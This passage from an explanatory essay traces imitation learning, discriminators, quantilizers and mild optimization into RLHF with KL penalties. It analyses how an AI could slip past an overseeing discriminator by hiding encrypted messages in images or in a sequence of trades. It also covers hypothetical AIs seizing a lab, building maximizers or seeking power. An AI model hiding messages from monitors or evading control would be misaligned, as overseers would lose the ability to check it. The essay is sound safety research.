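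Christiano didn't think this limited imitation to human ability, because the human demonstrator can use AI systems too. He also suspected researchers were already implicitly meeting their machines halfway, by choosing tasks and methods the machines could manage. In 2016 Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon directly combined apprenticeship learning with the adversarial framework. *RAIL* (2017) explains that their discriminator is trained to distinguish the expert's situation-action pairs from the machine's.

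### Why Christiano expected it to be safe

Christiano's first safety claim was that neither AI system optimizes for anything in the outside world. Training rewards Arthur and Eva only for their results in the guessing game, and all the planning to achieve *X* comes from Hugh. Christiano therefore thought a carefully engineered catastrophe was much less likely.

This holds only if Arthur treats the game purely as a matter of producing the right output. Eva's guess comes from a computer, and a system that could plan might improve its payoff by tampering with that computer. The generators in ordinary adversarial networks don't make such plans, since training only adjusts them towards outputs that the discriminator would accept. It is harder to be sure that a far more capable Arthur wouldn't. The claim is also weaker if Hugh relies on AI assistants, because they then do some of the planning.

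His second claim was that a catastrophic act would reveal the machine. Hugh is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so if Eva can recognize such an act, it has strong evidence that Arthur chose it. Arthur would lose the round, and the system could also refuse to carry out any action that Eva rates as probably Arthur's. The threshold for refusal has to be above 50%, because Eva would give every action by a perfect imitator a 50% chance of being Arthur's. At a 95% threshold, with Hugh and Arthur equally likely in advance, the system would block actions that Eva rates as at least 19 times as likely to come from Arthur as from Hugh.

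However, Eva has to recognize the harm before it happens. A chemical recipe with a dangerous by-product may look like any other recipe to an Eva that knows little chemistry. The comparison with Hugh also helps only if Hugh behaves well. Abbeel and Ng tested their method on five driving styles in a simulator, each demonstrated for two minutes. One style was to hit as many cars as possible, and the machine learned it too. Its average total for collisions was 0.133, slightly above the demonstrator's 0.117.

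Hugh must also understand Eva, or he won't know which parts of his behaviour to change. Christiano suggested detailed feedback that would let Hugh learn by trial and error, a discriminator simple enough to inspect, or one trained to explain its judgements. The last two are hard to achieve when the task is complicated. Hugh can read a few weights in the video game, but a discriminator that understands engineering reports may be about as hard to understand as the system it judges.

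### Hidden messages in cat drawings

An act can also be harmful in a way that no discriminator is likely to detect. Taylor considered this problem in Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, which compares two ways to train a machine to answer questions as a person would. One is the adversarial method. In the other, *retrodiction*, the machine outputs a probability distribution over possible answers, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual answer.

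Taylor uses Sudoku to illustrate a strength of the adversarial method. If the human always solves the puzzles and the machine can't, the discriminator can detect the failure just by checking the grid. With retrodiction, a low score could mean either that the machine is bad at the task or that the human is hard to predict. For example, a machine that fills 50 empty squares by guessing among nine digits gives the correct solution a log-probability of about −110 nats. That is a terrible score for a puzzle with only one solution, but it could be excellent for a page of prose, which a person might have written in many different ways.

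In Taylor's example of a weakness in the adversarial method, a person answers with photos of cat drawings, and the machine produces similar photos with secret messages encoded in them. If the discriminator can't detect the messages, it can't tell the machine's photos from the human's, and the training neither rewards nor discourages the messages.

Retrodiction discourages hidden messages without having to detect them. If the machine gives half its probability to photos with hidden messages, it has only half left for the photos that the human really sends, and it loses ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, on each one. The penalty shrinks as the messages become rarer. If one in a million of the machine's photos has a hidden message, it loses about a millionth of a nat per answer.

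Retrodiction has a limitation, because some human behaviour is easy to copy but hard to score. Suppose a person secretly picks two large prime numbers and writes down only their product. A machine can easily do the same, and a discriminator could not tell its output from the person's. To do well at retrodiction, the machine must show that the person's particular number was a likely one. That means recognizing it as the product of two large primes, which nobody knows how to do quickly. Taylor noted that behaviour that is efficient to imitate is not, in general, guaranteed to be efficient to model in this way. Taylor and colleagues found the same limitation in variational autoencoders, a popular method for learning to generate data, which can imitate a person efficiently only by using algorithms that also run in reverse.

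Another possible remedy is to let the discriminator see how the machine arrived at its answer. *informed oversight*, an article on how one agent can judge another, considers this approach. The judge sees the agent's thought processes as well as its action, so it can use all the information the agent had, including any message the agent meant to hide. But the judge has to understand something about how the agent thinks, and the article calls for a more general solution that requires fewer assumptions.

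### Copying only some aspects

Much of what people do is irrelevant to the task, so a designer may not want a machine to copy all of it. In *Selective similarity metrics for imitation*, Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicat (2016), looked for scores that reward a match in some respects more than in others. She compared this with Christiano's game, in which the human gives up certain habits and checks that the task still gets done. With a selective score, the designer instead decides in advance which differences the machine may ignore.

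Her simplest proposal was to match a few statistics. If the human answers a question with a number, the machine can learn the average and spread of those answers, then draw its own from a bell curve with the same average and spread. This method ignores everything else about the human's choices, which can be a serious omission. For example, a driver approaching a tree might swerve 10 degrees left half the time and 10 degrees right the other half. The matching bell curve has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, so about 38% of its draws are within 5 degrees of straight ahead, toward the tree.

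Another version infers a reward function from the human's actions, then runs an agent that pursues that reward somewhat randomly. This reproduces how often the human moves between certain kinds of situation, but not necessarily how the human decides. Taylor also suggested adding scores together, for example one for the probability of the human's exact actions and one for the statistics that matter most. If reporting probabilities honestly gives the best expected result under each score, it also does so under their sum.

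Taylor thought it unclear how safe any of this would be, since a machine that does a task differently from a human may be doing it dangerously. She hoped that flaws in a crude model of the human would not lead to extreme solutions, and she wanted someone to find a realistic case in which imitation through inferred rewards became dangerous. Her worry is fairly strong for the reward-seeking version, because it reintroduces a machine that pursues a reward, even if a noisy one, into a scheme meant to copy a person.

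### Misbehaviour in rare situations

Even a machine that matches its human in every audit might behave differently in situations that weren't audited. The machine-learning researcher David Krueger gave a reason to expect this in *imitation learning considered unsafe* (2019). People plan, so the simplest way to predict them may be to learn a planning process, and the machine is unlikely to learn exactly the right one. A person might plan only a certain distance ahead, or want only a limited amount of something, and the machine might learn a version without the limit. It would then plan toward goals of its own and have a reason to seek power. Krueger was uncertain how much this mattered.

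Someone replying in the discussion, apparently Taylor, argued that a discriminator could tell the imitator's behavior from the human's. Suppose the human could violently take control of the AI laboratory and never does. Even a discriminator that isn't very clever could predict that the human wouldn't do so in a new situation either, so an imitator that tried it would stand out. The commenter conceded that subtler methods of taking control would be harder to spot, and that the discriminator would have to see the imitator's internal workings to catch them. With that access, a discriminator at least as capable as the imitator should find it no harder to notice a harmful plan than the imitator found it to devise one.

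Krueger answered that it was unrealistic to count on an ideal discriminator. He was concerned with the systems people might build in the coming decades, and he didn't expect those to be indistinguishable from humans.

Random audits are little help with very rare failures. If a machine misbehaves in one situation in a million, 10,000 random audits have only about a 1% chance of including such a situation, so training will probably never penalize the behaviour. The reply's argument works better if Eva checks every action before the system carries it out. Eva can then catch a failure it never saw in training, as long as it recognizes the act as strange. Christiano's audits on suspicion would also find more failures than random audits, but only failures that look suspicious to some other system. If a planner conceals its intentions, each safeguard depends on a judge that can read the planner's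 reasoning, which ordinary adversarial training doesn't provide.

Whether training machines to imitate humans is safe was still in dispute in 2025. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examined six arguments, including Krueger's, that an advanced system trained this way could cause human extinction, and concluded that all six are flawed. They were defending supervised learning, in which a machine learns directly from examples of human behaviour. This needs no discriminator, so their conclusion could be right even if Eva would miss the rare failures.

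## How were human-like actions to be ranked without being over-optimized?

A perfect imitator is only as useful as the person it copies. To do better, it has to favour the actions that work best. This brings back the danger of *over-optimization*, in which a system raises a score so far that the quality it is meant to measure stops improving or falls. Several proposals from 2015 and 2016 therefore let the AI pick the more successful actions, but only from those a person might really have taken.

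### Advice that a lucky human could have given

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had been working on *reduced-impact* AI. Such a system is designed to leave the world looking as if it had never been switched on. The test is whether a very powerful future AI could tell that the system had run. But any useful message from the system would reveal that it had run.

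In *The AI, the best human advisor*, Armstrong proposed putting the AI in a box with a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain. If the AI sends no message, the emulation sends one instead, so a sensible message no longer proves that the AI was on. But an AI that cared only about escaping detection would copy the emulation exactly, so its advice would be no better than the emulation's.

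Suppose the operators want to make $10 million within a year. Armstrong assumed that the emulation, after three weeks of thinking by its own clock, would have a 0.1% chance of giving advice that achieved this, while the AI would almost certainly succeed. If the operators followed the advice and got rich, that would raise the odds that the AI wrote it by a factor of about 1,000. Armstrong exempted this clue by having the future AI take it as given that the operators got rich, and then judge whether anything else suggests that the AI was on.

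The AI can then succeed without penalty, but everything else about its message has to look human. Armstrong expected the AI to send advice that would work and that the emulation had at least a 0.01% chance of sending. A sensible person with three weeks to think is very unlikely to write a message that starts a world takeover, so Armstrong concluded that the AI wouldn't either.

The threshold is hard to apply to ordinary text, because any particular page of prose has a probability far below 1 in 10,000, even when its content is unremarkable. The rule makes more sense for a very short message, such as the names of two companies, or for a general kind of advice. But if it covers only the kind of advice, the AI can still choose the wording and could hide messages in it.

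Armstrong added two conditions. The AI and the imagined future AI have to agree on how likely the operators are to get rich with and without its help. The goal also has to be modest, because a large intended effect gives the AI more room to hide unintended ones.

One commenter observed that lowering the 0.1% figure allows more unusual and more effective advice, but also makes an unwanted result more likely. Even the best human advisor might recommend a strategy that leaves the client rich but causes a market crash or a civil war. The scheme is designed to exclude plans no human would think of, but a human could easily think of this one.

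### A solver and a judge

Another commenter thought the brain emulation was unnecessary, since a machine could learn to mimic people from their writing. In 2016 a contributor to LessWrong, a discussion forum, developed this idea into a scheme with two AI systems. The *solver* looks for an answer that is more than 50% likely to be right and tries to make it look like a person's work, while the *judge* is a discriminator.

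The judge learns only from correct human solutions. Otherwise it might treat a correct answer to a very hard problem as a sign that a machine wrote it, and the solver would have a reason to fail. The contributor also wanted the judge to have more computing power than the solver, and the solver to affect the world only through its text. The solver could aim for what a person would write after a year's work, which might include useful research papers.

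A commenter, evidently Christiano since he claims posts from Christiano's blog as his own, welcomed the idea in a reply but said it wasn't new. He thought that making the solver try to solve the problem gained very little. If people sometimes succeed, developers can train on only the successful attempts. A solver that passes for a successful human must already be succeeding, just as Arthur must in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. If people almost never succeed, the scheme won't give a good result anyway. The separate goal of solving the problem only adds pressure to find answers that seem right.

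The judge's extra computing power may not help much against hidden messages either. Another commenter imagined a man named Bob who publishes an encryption key, which lets anyone send him messages that only he can read. The solver could encrypt stock tips for Bob and hide them in the fine detail of a picture, where they would look like random noise to anyone without his private key. Even a judge with a thousand times the solver's computing power couldn't read them, because breaking the encryption takes exponentially more work than using it. The contributor answered that the fine detail of real pictures isn't perfectly random, so the judge might notice the noise without being able to decrypt it.

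Christiano regarded the extra goal as equivalent to Taylor's quantilizer, and preferred to replace both with bootstrapping. The resemblance shows in a case where one human attempt in 1,000 succeeds. A machine that copies only the successes makes each of them 1,000 times as likely, and a quantilizer limits that factor.

### How a quantilizer works

LessWrong's *Quantilization*, an index of writing on the subject, dates Taylor's first post listed there to 28 September 2015. A quantilizer needs a base distribution *γ*, a utility function *U*, and a fraction *q*. It sorts the actions by expected utility and works down from the top until the actions it has counted have a total probability of *q* under *γ*. Then it picks one of them at random, with the same relative probabilities as before:

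$$Q(a) = \begin{cases} \gamma(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is above the cut-off} \\ 0 & \text{if } a \text{ is below it.} \end{cases}$$

An action that straddles the cut-off gets whatever probability is left. When *q* is 1, the quantilizer imitates the human. As *q* approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer that chooses only among actions a human might take.

Another example, also with invented numbers, involves a more careful trader. This trader makes ordinary trades 80% of the time, earning $1 million, and well-researched trades 19.99% of the time, earning $10 million. The remaining 0.01% of the time, the trader causes a crash, earning $500 million and doing $10 billion of harm to other people. The utility function counts only the trader's profit.

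A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 takes the top 10% of this behaviour, which consists of the crash at 0.01% and well-researched trades at 9.99%. Dividing these probabilities by 0.1 gives a 0.1% chance of a crash and a 99.9% chance of a well-researched trade. The crash is now ten times as likely, and no action's probability can increase by more than that factor.

The limit on expected cost follows directly. Let *c(a)* be the harm done by action *a*, which is never negative. Since *Q(a)* is at most *γ(a)/q* for every action,

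$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c].$$

The designers only have to believe that the human does little harm on average. They don't have to know which actions are harmful, or even what kind of harm to look for.

The table shows what happens to the careful trader's business as *q* shrinks, in millions of dollars.

| Agent | Chance of a crash | Expected profit | Expected harm | Profit minus harm |
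|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator (*q* = 1) | 0.01% | 2.8 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.2 | 0.05% | 10.2 | 5 | 5.2 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | 0.1% | 10.5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.01 | 1% | 14.9 | 100 | −85.1 |
| Maximizer | 100% | 500 | 10,000 | −9,500 |

A little selection helps a lot here because the trader often makes well-researched trades, which are much better than ordinary ones. Beyond *q* = 0.2, profit barely rises while the harm keeps growing. If no common action were much better than the rest, imitation would be the best policy.

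In January 2016 Taylor used the same reasoning to connect quantilizers with *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure stops tracking what it stands for once people push hard on it. Suppose the utility function is wrong by at most *k* on average over the human's actions. It could still be wildly wrong about a rare one. The true expected utility of a quantilizer is then at least

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[U] - \frac{k}{q}.$$

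Designers who know *k* can choose the *q* that maximizes this figure. If the figure is negative for every *q*, the agent should do nothing.

### Why it is the best agent under its limit

Suppose the designers insist that the agent's expected cost must never exceed 1/*q* times the human's, whatever the costs turn out to be. Now imagine that all the harm comes from a single action *a\**, which costs 1, while every other action costs nothing. The agent's expected cost is then just the probability *P(a\*)* that it takes this action, and the human's is *γ(a\*)*. To respect the limit, the agent needs

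$$P(a^*) \le \frac{\gamma(a^*)}{q}.$$

Any of the actions could be the harmful one, so each has a cap of this kind on its probability. A quantilizer gets the most utility possible within these caps by giving the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then doing the same for the next best, until the probabilities add up to 1.

According to a comment in *Explained simply quantilizers*, this result is useful when designers can easily describe a policy they know to be safe but can say almost nothing about what makes other policies dangerous. If they know more about the danger, they may be able to do better.

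A quantilizer keeps the highest-scoring actions, even though they are the most likely to exploit an error, because discarding them would make the remaining actions more probable. Drawing from the top 10% makes each of those actions 10 times as likely as under the base distribution. Dropping the top 1% and drawing from the next 9% raises that to about 11 times and lowers the average score. *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution* includes the reply that trimming the top can be right under a different assumption, that the utility function becomes unreliable faster at high scores.

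The random choice is essential. An agent that instead maximized its utility minus a penalty for unusual actions would still usually settle on one action and take it every time. If the human took that action one time in 10,000, the agent would make it 10,000 times as likely, and all the hidden harm might come from that action. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains a single rotten one. The chosen apple is very likely to be fine, even if nobody has checked any particular apple.

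*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to a robot that sometimes receives false rewards. In its example, the robot's shower gives a falsely high reward, so a reward maximizer would stay there. The quantilizing robot wanders until it has visited every state, lists those with a reward above some threshold, picks one at random, and stays there. If 100 states pass the threshold and only the shower's reward is false, the robot has a 99% chance of choosing a state with real reward.

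This robot treats all states alike and doesn't imitate anyone. Its safety depends on high rewards rarely being false, and it has to visit every state before it chooses, which would be a bad idea anywhere a single visit could do lasting damage.

### Building one with a betting game

The simplest way to build a quantilizer is to take many samples from a good imitator. For *q* = 0.1, the system could generate 1,000 human-like actions, estimate the utility of each, and pick at random from the best 100. This takes a lot of computation when *q* is small. If *q* is one in a billion, the system would need about a billion samples to expect one from the top group.

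Christiano was interested in such small values, for which the AI would have to search for good actions. But it wasn't clear how to train such a system, because the limit has to hold for every possible cost function and nobody can list them all. In the comments on Taylor's post, Christiano suggested using only cost functions that a machine could learn, and training the model of costs alongside the quantilizer. In a reply, Taylor apparently proposed using a discriminator that places bets (the reply seems to be Taylor's because it mentions Christiano's post on mimicry).

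For *q* = 0.1, the discriminator could be shown an action that is equally likely to come from the AI or from the base distribution. It can decline to bet, or bet that the AI produced the action, winning $1 if it is right and losing $10 if it is wrong. A bet is worth making only if the action is more than ten times as likely to come from the AI, which means the discriminator must be more than 91% sure. Training penalizes the AI for the discriminator's winnings. If no possible bet makes money on average, every action is within its cap.

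This method doesn't require anyone to model the harm, but Christiano pointed out that it still covers only what the discriminator can learn. An encrypted message to Bob could be a million times as likely to come from the AI as from a human, but a discriminator that can't tell the message from noise would never detect the difference. LessWrong describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

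### Getting a machine to stop at good enough

Quantilizers were meant to be a step toward mild optimization. In Arbital's *Mild optimization*, Yudkowsky illustrates the goal with an AI that paints one car pink and then stops, instead of filling galaxies with pink cars or working on the twentieth decimal place of its car-painting score.

Mild optimization is different from low impact. An AI might paint one car and then go to extreme lengths to reduce its side effects to zero, for example by preventing anyone from noticing the new colour. Any small flaw in its measure of side effects would then matter a great deal. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that keeps its impact fairly low without trying to minimize it.

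Some ordinary software already optimizes mildly. Taylor and colleagues mention chess programs whose developers limit how far ahead the software searches so that people can enjoy playing against it. The real goal, to challenge players without crushing them, is hard to write down, but a limited search approximates it. Taylor and colleagues also mention *early stopping*, in which developers end training before a model fits its examples too closely.

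The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested *satisficing*, which means accepting any plan that is good enough. One way to attempt this is to limit the AI's utility to 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Like the order for exactly 1,000 paperclips, this fails because a plan with a 99.99% chance of success still scores higher than one with a 99.9% chance.

A better version accepts any plan whose expected utility is above a threshold, such as 0.95. The AI can now settle for a modest plan, but nothing requires it to. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that has to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% confidence. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, and it could carry out that plan because it passes the test. Bostrom acknowledged this flaw.

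A satisficer might also replace itself with a maximizer, since a maximizer would probably reach the threshold too. Arbital describes satisficing as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, because a satisficer approves of its own way of thinking but approves of other ways just as readily. Even without rewriting itself, a satisficer could still act like a maximizer, because at many points in its reasoning the very best option may be as easy to choose as a good one.

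A quantilizer has less reason to build a powerful maximizer, because high expected utility alone doesn't make an action likely. Suppose a person would build one with a probability of one in a million. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would do so at most one time in 10,000, however useful the maximizer would be, whereas a threshold satisficer has no such limit.

The protection is weaker if the people in the base distribution often build such things. Yudkowsky observed that a sufficiently capable person who wants to save effort might eventually build an AI to do the job. If engineers would hand a task to a maximizer 5% of the time, the same quantilizer could do so every time.

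The choice of base distribution also affects whether a quantilizer gathers power. The mathematical analysis in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers whose base distribution makes every outcome equally likely. Suppose an agent can reach 100 outcomes, and 99 of them require it to stay switched on. Whatever its goal, at least nine of the ten outcomes in its top 10% will require it to stay on. People usually stop working when their boss tells them to, so a base distribution taken from people would make stopping much more likely.

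### When decisions repeat

The limit on harm applies to a single decision. Taylor showed how it weakens across two, using a pair of games. In each, the player names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that much utility. All numbers are equally likely in the base distribution. A quantilizer with *q* = 12.5% that handles each game separately always names numbers between 0.875 and 1. If it handles the games together, it chooses from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5, which are the best eighth.

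Suppose harm occurs only when both numbers are above 0.875. The base distribution produces such a pair with probability 1/8 × 1/8, or 1 time in 64. The joint quantilizer produces one 1 time in 8, so its expected harm is 8 times that of the base distribution, as guaranteed. The separate quantilizer produces one every time, so its expected harm is 64 times that of the base distribution.

Over *n* separate decisions, the factor can grow to (1/*q*)*ⁿ*. Ten decisions at *q* = 0.1 could multiply the expected cost by 10 billion. To keep the factor at 10 over 100 decisions, the agent would have to draw from the top 97.7% each time, which involves very little selection.

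Treating all 100 decisions as one plan keeps the guarantee but gives up most of the benefit. In Taylor's number game, a quantilizer that draws from the top 10% of whole plans would average about 0.55 per game, compared with 0.5 for the base distribution. Drawing from the top 10% in each game separately would average 0.95.

The problem would mostly disappear if each decision caused its own separate harm. The total expected harm would then be at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution, however many decisions there were. Taylor warned against relying on this assumption. She imagined an AI that buys or sells one Google share every minute, with buying and selling equally likely in the base distribution. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting sequence as a program.

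An AI could use its trades to spell out the code of a dangerous AI by raising the probability of each choice it needs from 50% to 100%. Adding up the expected harm from each decision separately suggests a total at most twice that of the base distribution. Yet a sequence of a million such choices becomes 2 to the power of a million times as likely as before. Taylor didn't expect a quantilizer that treated each trade separately to do this, but the example shows that a pattern of decisions can be harmful even when each decision looks harmless. She hoped someone would find a rule that allowed ordinary repeated use while ruling out such patterns.

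In 2018 Vanessa Kosoy wrote two posts on quantilizing in finite Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of sequential decisions. The original guarantee is of little use for a system that makes thousands of choices a day, unless the designers can quantilize its behaviour as a whole or show that the total harm is just the sum of the harms from each choice.

### Risky habits and rare successes

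The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. Taylor and colleagues saw the main difficulty as finding one that is safe to sample from at random and whose top 1% will also probably solve the task. *Embedded Agency* raises the related questions of where a trusted distribution would come from, how to estimate its expected error, and how to decide how much risk to accept.

Human behaviour is an obvious candidate, but ordinary actions may already be risky. Taylor worried about butterfly effects, the large and unpredictable consequences of small acts. Suppose half of all ordinary actions do 1,000 units of good and the other half do 1,000 units of harm. A person who can't tell them apart does no net harm on average. But if we count only the harm, the base cost is 500, so the limit for *q* = 0.1 is 5,000. That limit rules out nothing, since no action does more than 1,000 units of harm.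 An AI that could predict these effects might choose mostly harmful actions if they happened to score well. Exact imitation avoids this problem because it preserves the good effects along with the bad.

In 2021 a critic objected that a quantilizer is much like a maximizer that can output only a limited number of bits. Picking the best of about 1,000 options takes ten bits, so a quantilizer with *q* = 1/1,000 should do about as well as a maximizer restricted to ten bits plus a constant. MIRI's researchers already doubted that limiting an AI's communication would make it safe, so the critic considered quantilizers a failure. But the argument assumes a base distribution over strategies in general, including computer programs, in which a short and dangerous program can be fairly likely. If the options are 1,000 things a person might do, ten bits of selection can't reach a plan that people would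 almost never think of.

That also limits what a quantilizer can achieve. Suppose people find a working plan with probability *s* and a catastrophic one with probability *r*. For success to be likely, *q* has to be about as small as *s*, and the chance of a catastrophe can then be as high as *r*/*s*. If people would find a cure once in a million attempts and cause a disaster once in a billion, a quantilizer could almost always find the cure with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. If those odds were swapped, the guarantee would offer no protection.

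Arbital raises a similar concern about the long run. If a very good future is unlikely given how things stand now, a quantilizer may by design fall short of it. Designers could use a more capable base distribution, such as the behaviour of exceptional scientists, and so need less selection to get a useful result. But more capable people are also better at causing harm, including by accident. A brilliant biologist is more likely than most people to find a cure, but also to invent a technique that makes it easier to engineer a pandemic.

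## What did language-model training keep and drop from these schemes?

By 2022, AI developers had a standard way to train language models, in which a model first imitates people and then learns to produce what people rate highly. This method resembles what Christiano and Taylor had proposed, but only part of it came from them, and it left out several features meant to make their schemes safe.

### The four stages

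OpenAI's InstructGPT is a well-documented example. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they made it:

1. They started from GPT-3, a model pretrained on internet text. Pretraining adjusts a model to give a high probability to each next *token*, a word or part of a word, given the text before it.
2. About 40 contractors wrote good responses to users' requests, and the model trained on these demonstrations. This stage used about 13,000 requests.
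3. The contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same request. A second model, the *reward model*, learned from these rankings to score responses.
4. The language model practised on another 31,000 requests. Reinforcement learning raised its scores from the reward model, minus a penalty for departing from the model that came out of stage 2.

The difference between the reward model's scores for two responses is the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers the higher-scoring one, so with a difference of 2, a person would prefer it about 88% of the time.

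When InstructGPT and GPT-3 both had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), raters preferred InstructGPT's responses 85% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. Models trained only on demonstrations ranked between GPT-3 and InstructGPT.

Stage 4 is closer to approval-direction than most reinforcement learning is. Each round ends after one request, one response and one score, so training doesn't reward the model for starting a plan to manipulate its rater over several rounds.

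| Part of the method | Closest earlier idea | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on human text | Taylor's retrodiction, which also scores log probability | Resemblance |
| Training on demonstrations | Imitation | Resemblance, since imitation was already common |
| Reward model | Approval | Partly direct, through Christiano's own work |
| KL penalty | Quantilizer's limit on departing from human behaviour | Resemblance |
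| Best-of-*n* sampling | Quantilizer built from many samples | Resemblance |

### How approval and imitation came together

Christiano co-wrote the main papers that led to InstructGPT. He has said that he first wrote about the approach in 2015, and that he worked on RLHF from 2017 partly to make possible more ambitious schemes such as iterated amplification. Many researchers had doubted that training AI on expensive human judgements was practical.

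*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used approval without imitation. People watched pairs of one- or two-second video clips and chose the better one. A reward model learned from their choices while the agent trained to maximize the predicted reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback.

This method was meant to teach tasks that people can recognize but can't demonstrate, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a very inhuman body. It didn't require the robot to move like a person. Christiano and colleagues credited earlier papers on learning from preferences, by Akrour and others, with the same basic approach.

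In 2018 Ibarz and colleagues added human demonstrations. According to the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), they first trained the agent on the demonstrations, then included the demonstrations in the comparisons, assuming that the human's behaviour was always better than the agent's. A reward model trained on such pairs partly learns to distinguish human behaviour from the agent's, which was Eva's role in Christiano's game.

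*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) started with a model that could already write and used a new kind of anchor, a penalty for moving away from the model's original probabilities. From 5,000 human comparisons, the model learned to continue stories in a more cheerful or more descriptive style. Raters preferred its continuations to the original model's about 86% to 88% of the time.

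"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" penalizes the model for drifting from the original language model, an idea it credits to work by Jaques and colleagues on music and dialogue. It gives three reasons for the penalty. The penalty keeps the model's responses varied, and it keeps them close to the kind of text on which the reward model is valid. It was also meant to keep the story coherent, because raters judged only the style.

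*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) repeated the first two reasons, and Ouyang and colleagues wanted to reduce over-optimization of the reward model. So the penalty's main purpose was to protect a fallible score from over-optimization. Taylor had used quantilizers for the same purpose when she assumed that a utility function was roughly right about ordinary human actions. The stated reasons for the penalty did not include the hope that a machine would do nothing its human wouldn't do.

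Stiennon and colleagues also explained why imitation wasn't enough. Training on log probability treats an invented fact and an unusual synonym as the same kind of error, and it rewards a model for reproducing bad human summaries as well as good ones. Summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model beat the human-written ones in 61% of comparisons, compared with 43% for a model about ten times larger that was trained to imitate.

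### Human-like text, reweighted by approval

Let *π*₀ be the reference model, *π* the model in training, and *r(y)* the reward for response *y*. The training objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where *β* sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best possible *π*, define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

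Dividing by *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging the definition gives *r(y)* = *β* ln(*π*\*(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*)) + *β* ln *Z*. If we substitute this into the objective, *π*₀ cancels and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on *π*, and the divergence is never negative. The objective is therefore highest when *π* equals *π*\*.

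This formula combines the two tests from the early proposals. The factor *π*₀(*y*) is the probability that the reference model, which was trained to imitate humans, would write the response, and the exponential increases with the reward model's rating of it. A very large *β* reproduces the reference model, while a very small one gives a maximizer that chooses among the responses the reference model could produce. Varying the quantilizer's *q* moves between the same extremes.

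Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as an update of beliefs, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Without a penalty, the best strategy puts all the probability on the single response with the highest reward. They called this *distribution collapse* and pointed out that it would happen even with a perfect reward. They argued that RLHF works more because it keeps the model close to a target distribution than because it maximizes reward.

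For the final version of InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues kept the KL penalty and mixed more prediction of pretraining text into the training, because the model had become worse at some standard language tests. The KL penalty discourages responses that the reference model would hardly ever give, whereas predicting human text discourages the model from giving too little probability to things that people do write.

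### The quantilizer's cap

The KL penalty lacks the quantilizer's limit of 1/*q* on how much more likely an action can become. It depends on the *average* departure from the reference model, so a rare action can become far more likely with little increase in the penalty.

The example of the careful trader shows how much this matters. A rare crash earns the trader $500 million, while a well-researched trade earns $10 million. In the table, the reward is profit in millions of dollars, and the rows with a KL penalty use the formula for *π*\*.

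| Method | Well-researched trades | Crashes | Expected profit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 20.0% | 0.01% | 2.8 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 10.5 |
| Best of 10 samples | 89.2% | 0.1% | 9.5 |
| KL penalty, *β* = 200 | 20.7% | 0.12% | 3.5 |
| KL penalty, *β* = 100 | 21.2% | 1.4% | 10.0 |
| KL penalty, *β* = 50 | 7.5% | 67.5% | 338.5 |

At *β* = 100, a crash is 142 times as likely as before, yet the divergence from the trader is only 0.06 nats. The quantilizer diverges by 2.3 nats but makes a crash only ten times as likely. Halving *β* to 50 makes crashes the usual outcome.

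The example is deliberately extreme because it gives one action an enormous reward. If the designers capped the profit they counted at $10 million, a crash would earn no more reward than a well-researched trade, and the crash's probability would stay at 0.05% even with *β* = 1. With a KL penalty, the limit on any response's probability depends on the maximum possible reward, which designers may not know when the reward comes from a learned model.

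*Best-of-n sampling* keeps a hard cap on how much more likely any response can become. The system draws *n* responses from the reference model, scores them, and uses the best one, without further training. A response can be chosen only if it is among the *n* draws, and the chance of that is at most *n* times its original probability. Best-of-10 therefore has the same cap as a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1, although it is slightly less effective at selecting high-scoring responses.

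Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-*n* to compare different ways of scoring summaries. Its drawback is cost. If no two responses tie, its divergence from the reference model is

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n} \text{ nats},$$

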